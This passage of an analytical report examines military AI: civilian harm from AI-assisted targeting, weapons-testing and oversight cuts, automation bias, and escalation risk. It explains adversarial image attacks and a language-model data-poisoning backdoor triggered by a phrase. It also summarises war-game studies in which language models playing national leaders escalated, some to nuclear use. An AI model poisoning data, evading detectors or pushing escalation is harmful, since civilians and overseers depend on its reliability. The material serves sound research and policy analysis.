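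Even if no Chinese engineer could refuse, an American engineer would still have to decide which military work to take. China's weapons programmes are a reason to help Taiwan build interceptors, for example, but they do little to justify building software for choosing targets in Iran.

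## Does AI-assisted targeting spare civilians?

Supporters of military AI expect good software to prevent mistaken killings, and some engineers take defence work for that reason. The obvious test is to compare strikes planned with the software to similar strikes planned without it, but no armed force appears to have published such a comparison. The public evidence is mainly a few well-documented mistakes, a before-and-after study, and statements by people who build or use the systems.

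### Why accuracy figures mislead

Suppose a district has 10,000 buildings, of which 200 are lawful targets, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of the targets and 95% of the other buildings. It flags 190 of the 200 targets and also 490 (5%) of the other 9,800 buildings.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Other buildings | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
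| All buildings | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 flagged buildings, or 28%, are lawful targets. The other buildings are so much more common that even the small share wrongly flagged outnumbers the real targets. The proportion of correct flags depends on the base rate, which is the share of all buildings that are lawful targets. On a military base where half the buildings were lawful targets, 95% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. To do as well in the district, it would have to label 99.9% of the other buildings correctly. A program that flagged nothing would be right about 98% of the district's buildings, so overall accuracy is a very poor measure of how many civilians are at risk.

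Analysts are supposed to check the flags before anyone attacks. If they reject nine in ten of the false flags and keep all the correct ones, 49 wrong buildings remain on a list of 239. If they reject only half of the false flags, 245 wrong buildings remain on a list of 435.

A lower error rate also does not guarantee fewer errors. An air force that makes a mistake in 10% of 100 strikes makes 10 mistakes. If software halves the error rate but lets the air force carry out 300 strikes, the total rises to 15. If the air force would have carried out 300 strikes without the software, it would have made 30 mistakes, so the software prevented 15. The precision argument therefore depends on what commanders do with the time the software saves.

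### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers had heard that war had begun and were calling parents to collect their children. A Red Crescent doctor quoted by Airwars (2026) said that staff moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first missile, and that the second missile had hit that area too.

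Airwars has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. A UN fact-finding mission reported the same two figures. Iranian state media had reported 168 deaths, but Minab's prosecutor lowered the total to 156, including an unborn child, in April after further investigation. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, put the number at 175 or more in March.

Accurate weapons spare civilians only if someone chooses the right target. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that highly accurate guided weapons hit the school and had not gone astray. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which showed that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared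 between 2013 and 2016.

In September 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation that cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes it in detail, but the headline overstates the case, because the officials named several causes and the Pentagon has published no finding. American databases still listed the school as a military site. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.

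Maven then included the site among its recommended targets for the first day. Bloomberg's sources said that some staff at Central Command trusted its recommendations too much, and that some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Lists of proposed targets took minutes to prepare, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

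No specialist in civilian harm assessed the Minab site beforehand. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme that called for closer analysis of risks to civilians before an attack, including real-time maps of where they were. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, as Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten to one. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm. This is a prediction, but a commercial satellite picture did show the warning signs at Minab.

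The UN mission found reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime, because it was directed at a civilian object. A criminal court would apply a higher standard of proof and would also have to examine what particular people knew and intended. Much of the evidence about that is still secret.

The Pentagon's preliminary assessment in March attributed the strike to a "targeting error", Turse reported. In early July, an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had known almost immediately that something had hit the site of the school. Lawmakers demanded the full findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report of further delay. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections, and by 23 October the Pentagon had not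 announced a release date. The public does not know who approved the target, what Maven showed them or whether the screen gave the age of the record.

### Data, software and people

The clearest fault at Minab was a record that had been out of date since before Maven existed in its present form. Staff working from paper could have made the same mistake. In 1999, long before Project Maven, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the agency had picked the wrong building and that the databases meant to catch such mistakes still listed the embassy at its old address.

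It is harder to say whether the software failed. Maven reportedly passed on a record that described a military site, and did not misread a picture or confuse two buildings. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. That would be a good defence if the Pentagon had asked only for a tool to organise targets, but some users apparently believed that Maven would also catch bad records. A system that leaves its users with that belief has a design fault, even if its code works as intended.

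People made the other mistakes. Nobody made sure that the 2019 correction reached the main database, officials cut the specialists who might have rechecked the building, and commanders approved the attack. According to Klare, officials told The New York Times in March that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology. Bloomberg's later account fits this explanation, because trusting a machine too much is also a human error, though one that engineers of later systems still have to prevent.

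Time pressure may have contributed. One person reviewing the first day's 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift would have had 29 seconds for each. At ten minutes per target, about 21 people could have reviewed them all in the same shift. Many of the targets had been on lists for months or years, so the Pentagon could also have spread the checks over a longer period. The attackers chose the date and pace of the assault, so haste is a weaker excuse for them than it would be for troops under fire.

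### Maven's early use in Somalia

Minab is a single strike. The closest thing to a study of many strikes is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by Airwars with The Intercept. It compares Airwars' records for Somalia from the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Project Maven's computer vision arrived at an airbase there that American special forces used. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which the deaths per strike are calculated.

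| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 additional deaths came from a higher rate of deaths per strike. Faster targeting is one of Maven's goals, so the software may have contributed to the increase in strikes, but several other things changed at about the same time.

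Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Trump's administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The military also began to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised the number of deaths even without AI.

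The increase in the share of harmful strikes could also easily be due to chance. The share rose from about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five), and a gap this size is weak evidence when both groups are small.

The quality of the records is another problem. Much of the information on strikes before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, so the method of gathering reports may have changed partway through the second period. The same page lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents with fair evidence or American confirmation. The study's figures for just four years total at least 104, which suggests that the study included some incidents with weaker evidence.

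The US military's own count is far lower. By early 2020 it had acknowledged two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child who died in April 2018 (The Intercept, 2020). An investigation by The Intercept (2023) found that the Americans had mistaken the two for one adult man. The strike came four months after Maven's arrival, but there is no public evidence that the software played a part in it.

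*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi's version for The Intercept, says there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair conclusion from these figures, but they do not show that Maven caused the additional deaths. Shabibi acknowledges that secrecy about which strikes used AI makes Maven's role almost impossible to establish.

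Early Maven models were unreliable. Katrina Manson reports in her book on the project that they detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. They are also weak evidence about the models in use today.

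Accurate detection can do harm too. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle but the commander misjudged who was in it.

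### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's best-known targeting systems are the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a targeting system had produced 100 a day during the 2021 war.

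Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from an April 2024 report by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred and found the label right about 90% of the time. Some officers said they then spent around 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

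The sample came from people Lavender had already marked, so the 90% is the share of marked people whose labels staff judged correct, and the base-rate problem doesn't apply. A 10% error rate among 37,000 people would still mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. Nobody outside the military knows how many of them the military attacked, or how strict the staff were in judging a label correct. If they counted police officers or militants' relatives as correct matches, the true error rate was higher.

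The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. A database can also contain scores, so part of this dispute is about wording. The more important disagreement is about how much checking took place. Abraham's anonymous sources describe what some analysts did, while the military's rules show only what analysts were supposed to do.

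Abraham's sources also said the military accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one low-ranking militant early in the war, and often struck such people at home. The military denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes and said it assesses proportionality for each strike. Better identification protects people whom an army would otherwise mistake for fighters. If the sources are right, even a perfect version of Lavender would have spared few of the relatives and neighbours who died, because the military had decided to accept their deaths.

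### The evidence for greater precision

The changes that followed Minab are the most promising evidence for the precision argument. Palantir worked with Central Command and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of software changes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more public information about civilian activity and tightened the rules for refreshing old targets before a strike.

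A tool that checks existing targets can make errors at a rate that would be disastrous in a tool that finds new targets. Suppose a list of 1,000 planned targets contains 10 mistakes, and the tool catches 90% of mistakes but also flags 10% of the good targets. It flags nine mistakes and 99 good targets. Analysts recheck those 108 sites, and one mistake remains on the list. Fewer than a tenth of the flags are correct, but most false alarms only take up an analyst's time. The software can also compare every site with a new picture each week, which few armies have the staff to do.

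The tool would help less if staff treated the remaining 892 targets as safe and stopped checking them. Maven also cannot correct the authoritative database, so the same error may appear again in another list. The Pentagon says that people still decide whether to remove a target. No published figures show how many mistakes the new checks have caught. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that bad intelligence could lead to another deadly error.

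Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The company sells the technology, so it has an interest in making this claim, and it gave no figures. Its engineers have built tools that could plausibly protect civilians, including one that searches reports for signs of people near a target, but it is still unknown whether such tools have reduced civilian deaths.

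### The missing comparison

A convincing study would compare strikes with and without AI in the same war, against similar targets and under the same rules of engagement, using an independent count of civilian deaths. It would also have to report the number of strikes, since a tool could reduce deaths per strike and still increase total deaths if it led to more strikes.

Such a study would need many strikes. If 5% of strikes without AI harmed civilians and AI halved that share, researchers would need about 900 strikes in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If AI reduced the share only to 4%, they would need about 6,700 in each. Comparing the number of deaths would require even more strikes, because a few attacks can account for most of the deaths. In a report that Congress required, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians,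 according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). That is more than Airwars' minimum estimate of civilian deaths from all 217 strikes in the Somalia study.

The Iran campaign, with 13,000 targets, was probably large enough for such a study, but the US military has said it cannot tell which strikes used AI. If staff used Maven for nearly all the strikes, there would also be no comparison group. Information about the victims is becoming scarcer. US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, then announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

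The Pentagon could test the checking tools without waiting for another war. Engineers could run them on old target lists that contain known mistakes, using only the information available at the time, and count how many mistakes the tools catch and how many valid targets they wrongly flag. A second group of analysts could review the same lists without the tools. This test would show whether the software would have flagged the school in Minab, though not how commanders behave under pressure.

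## Can these systems be tested and supervised?

A trained model is reliable only on data that resemble its training examples, so a tool that catches every known mistake in an old target list may still fail in the next war. Armed forces try to manage this risk by testing systems before adopting them and having people check the output.

### Why war is hard for machine learning

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the conditions in which people use it. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that looked for missiles. It did well on pictures of a single missile seen at an angle. On pictures from another sensor, showing several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. A model's confidence score also comes from its training, so it may not fall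 when conditions change. Civilian models have the same problem. In WILDS, a set of tests published in 2021, a model learned to recognise land use from satellite pictures taken before 2013. It correctly labelled just over half of the pictures from 2016 onwards, but only about a third of those from Africa.

Data on real combat are scarce. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) lists "combat-proven operational data from two decades" as an American advantage. Most of those data come from wars against insurgents, so they probably show many pickup trucks and few modern Chinese missile launchers. Ukraine has far more recent data. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system, had collected 2 million hours of drone video, but it all comes from one war. Simulated images can fill some gaps, but they differ from real ones.

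Enemies also change what the sensors detect. Russia has laid car tyres across the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said in 2024 that the tyres made it hard for many vision models to recognise a plane. Ukraine built wooden copies of an American rocket launcher, and The Washington Post reported in 2022 that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at them. Decoys fool people too, but if every unit uses the same model, a trick that works against one unit will probably work against all of them.

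A more precise trick is to alter a picture slightly to exploit how the model adds up evidence. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds the results and reports a tank if the total is above zero. The weights average 0.01 in size. An attacker who shifts every pixel by one unit of brightness, each in the direction that lowers the total, reduces it by 10,000 × 0.01, or 100. That may be enough to hide the tank, yet no person would notice the change. Real networks are more complicated but have a similar weakness. In 2020 Richard den Hollander and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO designed patterned patches that, when added to aerial pictures, hid parked aircraft from a common detection program. Such attacks work best if the attacker has a copy of the model or a similar one.

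Attackers can also poison the training data. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents could make a language model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number needed was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. These models were small and the behaviour was harmless, so the result may not apply to subtler attacks on larger models. There appears to be no public case of an enemy poisoning a targeting model this way. Such poisoning would be hard to detect, because the model would pass every test that did not include the trigger.

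### How armed forces test a system

The Department of Defense's detailed guidance on testing AI is recent. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests, and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier stages.

Engineers normally begin testing by writing down what the system must do. For a drone's recognition software, they specify which vehicles it must recognise, from what height and in what weather, and how many errors are acceptable. They then count the model's mistakes on labelled pictures kept out of its training. After that, they install the model in the drone and measure again, since vibration or a slow processor can worsen its performance.

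In developmental testing, engineers and contractors fly a drone in simulations and on test ranges, and fix the faults they find. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the finished system on realistic missions while a mock enemy hides, jams signals and sets out decoys. Live-fire tests measure what a weapon does to its target and how well military vehicles and their crews survive attack. Evaluators report the results, and officials decide whether to adopt the system. Engineers should keep measuring an adopted system's performance and retest it when something changes. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical scores may not match performance in operations, so engineers cannot rely on those scores alone.

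### What a perfect test result proves

A system with a true failure rate of p has a (1 − p)³⁰⁰ chance of completing 300 independent trials without a failure. A system that fails once in every 100 uses would therefore pass about 5% of the time, so 300 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that remains possible | Failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
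|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Lowering the limit on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many trials. If one trial fails, evaluators need about 470 trials, instead of 300, to support the same 1% limit. Three hundred pictures from a single flight aren't 300 independent trials, because they show the same light, terrain and vehicles.

The result also applies only to the conditions tested. If engineers divide 300 trials equally among ten kinds of terrain and weather, each kind gets 30, and the failure rate in any one could still be 9.5%. If they never test in snow, the result sets no limit on failures in snow. An enemy will look for the conditions in which the system fails, so a fault that is rare in random trials may be common in battle.

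Simulation allows many more trials than live testing. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, accepts in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that testing every combat scenario live is not feasible. It adds that testers must continually check simulations against physical results.

### Cuts to the independent test office

Congress created this office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983. The armed services run most of the tests, and DOT&E oversees their plans and judges the results independently.

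In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of those posts were filled at the time. By January 2026 the office had 45 posts, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The office oversaw 265 programmes in the 2024 financial year and 173 in 2025. Some left the list because their tests had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled them, so the fall overstates the loss of scrutiny.

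The loss matters particularly for AI. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reorganisation abolished the directorate responsible for emerging technologies. That directorate had sponsored research on how to test AI and constantly changing software, including the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023). The oversight list included only 15 of about 110 fast-tracked weapons projects. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that a separate Pentagon office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

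Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year and speed up deliveries. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) said the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. GAO found a greater risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented" shortfalls. It found no confirmed case, but this is only slightly reassuring because a smaller office is less likely to find one.

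DOT&E also plans to reduce or eliminate the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Testers who join a project early can catch faults while they are cheap to fix, but if they help shape the system, they may find it harder to judge it independently.

### Approving software that keeps changing

A result from 300 trials applies only to the version that engineers tested. If a supplier updated its model every week and each version needed 300 new trials, testers would have to run 15,600 a year. Software teams instead use regression tests, in which a computer repeats a stored set of checks after every change and the team holds back a version that does worse. The Pentagon's *Software Developmental Test and Evaluation in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) covers this kind of continuous development. In a separate review, GAO found some practices of this kind in the Pentagon's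 policies for software and urgent projects, but few in the policies that govern most weapons spending. Stored checks take little effort to repeat, but they miss new kinds of error, and developers who tune a model to pass them may improve its score more than its performance.

New software also needs security approval before it can run on military networks. In October 2026 the Army opened Project Gatekeeper to speed up approval and planned to add frontier models to the security testing, according to Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*. The approval covers whether software is safe to connect, not whether it can tell a school from a barracks.

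The Department of War strategy calls for the newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. It lists testing among the "blockers" to faster adoption and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. It gives no procedure for testing each new model. Hegseth argues that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be true for soldiers who have no defence against a new drone, because even an unreliable jammer could save them. His argument is less convincing for a model that summarises intelligence, since staff can keep using last month's version while engineers test the new one.

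Rushing military AI into use may not speed up its adoption. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that soldiers learn to distrust and avoid a model if nobody has worked out how it fails. They add that the White House's June memorandum does not specify which office must check that systems are reliable and provides no money for the work. Directive 3000.09 requires a new review after major changes to many autonomous weapons, but decision-support software can change without one.

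### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment on it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether the adviser was described as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

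People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same is true of soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make some of them too trusting.

In 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. When the AI was wrong in an easier round, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the civilians 18%, after adjustment for practice scores and other differences. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to the civilians.

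The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because the number of trials roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. That total includes rounds in which the person already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from cadets earning a little course credit, and officers in a war may behave differently. Training may not explain the whole difference, since the cadets differed from the civilians in other ways and took the test three years later. The experiment measured only how often people followed bad advice. It could not measure how often they failed to act because the software gave no warning, which is the more relevant mistake for an outdated record like the one at Minab.

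People can become worse at catching software's mistakes as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its mistakes, so 2% of all cases end in error. If a new model is wrong only 2% of the time but reviewers relax and catch just 20% of its mistakes, the final error rate falls only slightly, from 2% to 1.6%.

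### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the descending aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the Tornado had not responded to the battery's electronic friend-or-foe signal and that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

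Ten days later, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre recounts that the software had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer told the crews to make their launchers ready but did not order them to fire. One battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as its launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, so the batteries may have had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, enough to make even a one-in-a-million error likely. In principle, the crews could have stopped the launches, but they had little time and no easy way to tell a false track from a real missile.

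People can also make things worse by overruling a machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Crews therefore need training to judge when to trust the system and when to doubt it.

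### How long reviewers have

If one team had reviewed all 1,000 targets of the Iran war's first day over 24 hours, it would have had 86 seconds for each. Ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes per target. Kane and Chaudhry cite a claim that Maven has raised the possible pace to 5,000 targets a day, which would leave the same ten teams less than three minutes per target.

Advance planning changes these figures a lot. If ten teams had worked eight hours a day for 180 days before the war, they could have spent more than 14 hours on each of the 1,000 targets. If instead 700 targets came from old lists and needed only a five-minute check on the day, the ten teams would have about 36 minutes for each of the 300 new ones.

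The pace of strikes therefore does not show how carefully anyone reviewed the targets. But early reviews can go out of date, so staff still need time for a final check against recent information.

### What engineers can build in

Engineers can make people form their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs reduced overreliance on AI more than just explaining its advice did. Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped most. Targeting software could show an analyst a new picture of a building and ask what the building is before displaying the stored label. If this added one minute per target, 1,000 targets would take about 17 more hours, or less than two hours for each of ten analysts.

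Reviewers are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched simulated baggage images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Engineers could put known false targets into the review queue, as airport scanners do with images of weapons, and tell reviewers when they miss one. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, their commander knows that the human check misses about a fifth of such mistakes. The software must remove the false targets before anyone can send them to a weapon. In a 2007 study, Wolfe's group found that people missed fewer targets when they were given short periods of frequent targets with feedback, though apparently nobody has published a similar test with military targeting staff.

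Training a model on altered pictures can make it harder to fool. In work that Aleksander Madry and colleagues released in 2017, this raised a classifier's accuracy under a strong attack from about 4% to 46%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95% to 87%. By 2024, the best published accuracy under attack on the same set of small pictures was about 74%. This is real progress, but an enemy can use kinds of alteration that the engineers did not train against.

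Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose that armed forces fix the version of each model in use, keep the ability to restore an earlier one, and allow no attack based on a model's output alone. They report no experiment, but restoring an earlier version would clearly help if an update went wrong. They would also log the model, its version, the request and any human intervention. With such logs, the US military could see which strikes had used AI and whether the people who approved them had ever changed the model's output.

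## Does military AI make war more likely or harder to stop?

Most of the harms described so far happen in wars that people have already decided to fight, but military AI could also affect that decision. Critics fear that rivals will rush weapons into service, that governments will fight more readily when they risk machines instead of soldiers, that automated forces will react to each other before leaders can intervene, and that software will recommend escalation. Supporters answer each concern with a version of the deterrence argument.

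### Racing to deploy

Suppose two rival countries have each developed a drone swarm and can deploy it now or test it for another year. If both test, each rates the outcome 3. If both deploy now, accidents are more likely and each rates the outcome 1. If only one deploys, it gains a military lead and rates the outcome 4, while the other rates it 0. Each country is better off deploying, whether its rival tests (4 instead of 3) or deploys (1 instead of 0). So both deploy, and both end up worse off than if both had tested.

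American and Chinese leaders talk as if they were in such a race. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

Defenders of deterrence reply that the 0 may stand for an invasion. A country that expects one, and cannot persuade its rival to wait, has good reason to deploy early. This argument is convincing when the rival really is about to deploy, but less so when each side only assumes the other is. Neither can easily check, because outsiders can't see how thoroughly a country has tested its software the way they can count its ships.

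### Fighting at a lower cost

In the earlier deterrence example, a government with a 40% chance of winning a conquest worth 100 did not attack because it expected to lose 50 in the fighting. If uncrewed weapons cut those losses to 30, it would expect a net gain of 10 and attack. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) notes that studies of autonomous weapons by the Red Cross, the UN and Human Rights Watch have focused on this temptation. Fewer casualties could also prolong a war, since soldiers' deaths put more pressure on a government to negotiate than lost drones do.

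But the defender can use machines too. If they reduce the attacker's chance of success to 25%, the attacker expects to lose 5 and does not attack. Uncrewed forces can also make a promise to defend an ally more believable. China may doubt that the United States would risk thousands of sailors for Taiwan, but find it easier to believe that the United States would risk drones.

The effect of military AI on war depends on which side it helps more. In Ukraine, both armies have suffered heavy losses despite using huge numbers of drones, so a long war between well-matched countries may still bring heavy losses. The concern that AI makes war more likely is more serious when a powerful country considers striking a weak one that can't hit back.

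### Reacting faster than leaders

Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with armed drone boats that return fire automatically. One boat's software misreads a sudden turn as an attack and fires. The other side's boats detect a real shot and fire back, and more boats join in. By the time the governments hear about it, each has evidence that the other attacked. If the boats meet 100 times a day and the software misreads one encounter in 10,000, a fight like this would start about every 100 days. A person who reviewed each decision to fire and caught nine in ten false alarms would lengthen that to nearly three years, but only if the boats could wait for an answer.

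Leaders may have very little time to decide, even when a person must approve the response. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), experts from both countries warn that if an AI system disrupted nuclear command or began a military cyberattack, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to judge whether the other government was responsible.

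Supporters of automation can reply that a fast response makes a surprise attack less attractive, because the attacker can't destroy the other side's forces before those forces can respond. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites research suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. But with less human control, nobody may be able to stop the response to a false alarm. Armed forces can get much of the benefit by automating only their defences. A ship's gun can shoot down an incoming missile within seconds, while a person decides whether to attack whoever launched it.

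### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have had language models play national leaders to test whether they favour escalation. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model lead fictional countries for 14 simulated days. The models chose from 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten games for each of five models in three scenarios, and scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

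Every model's average score rose from start to finish in every scenario, though most increases were not statistically significant. When the game began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in 0.1–0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7% of its actions, and its output once included the reason "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now obsolete, and some of the countries had conflicting goals from the start, which made conflict more likely.

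Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each player predicted the other's move, announced its own, and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more severe one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew that this was an accident.

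At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
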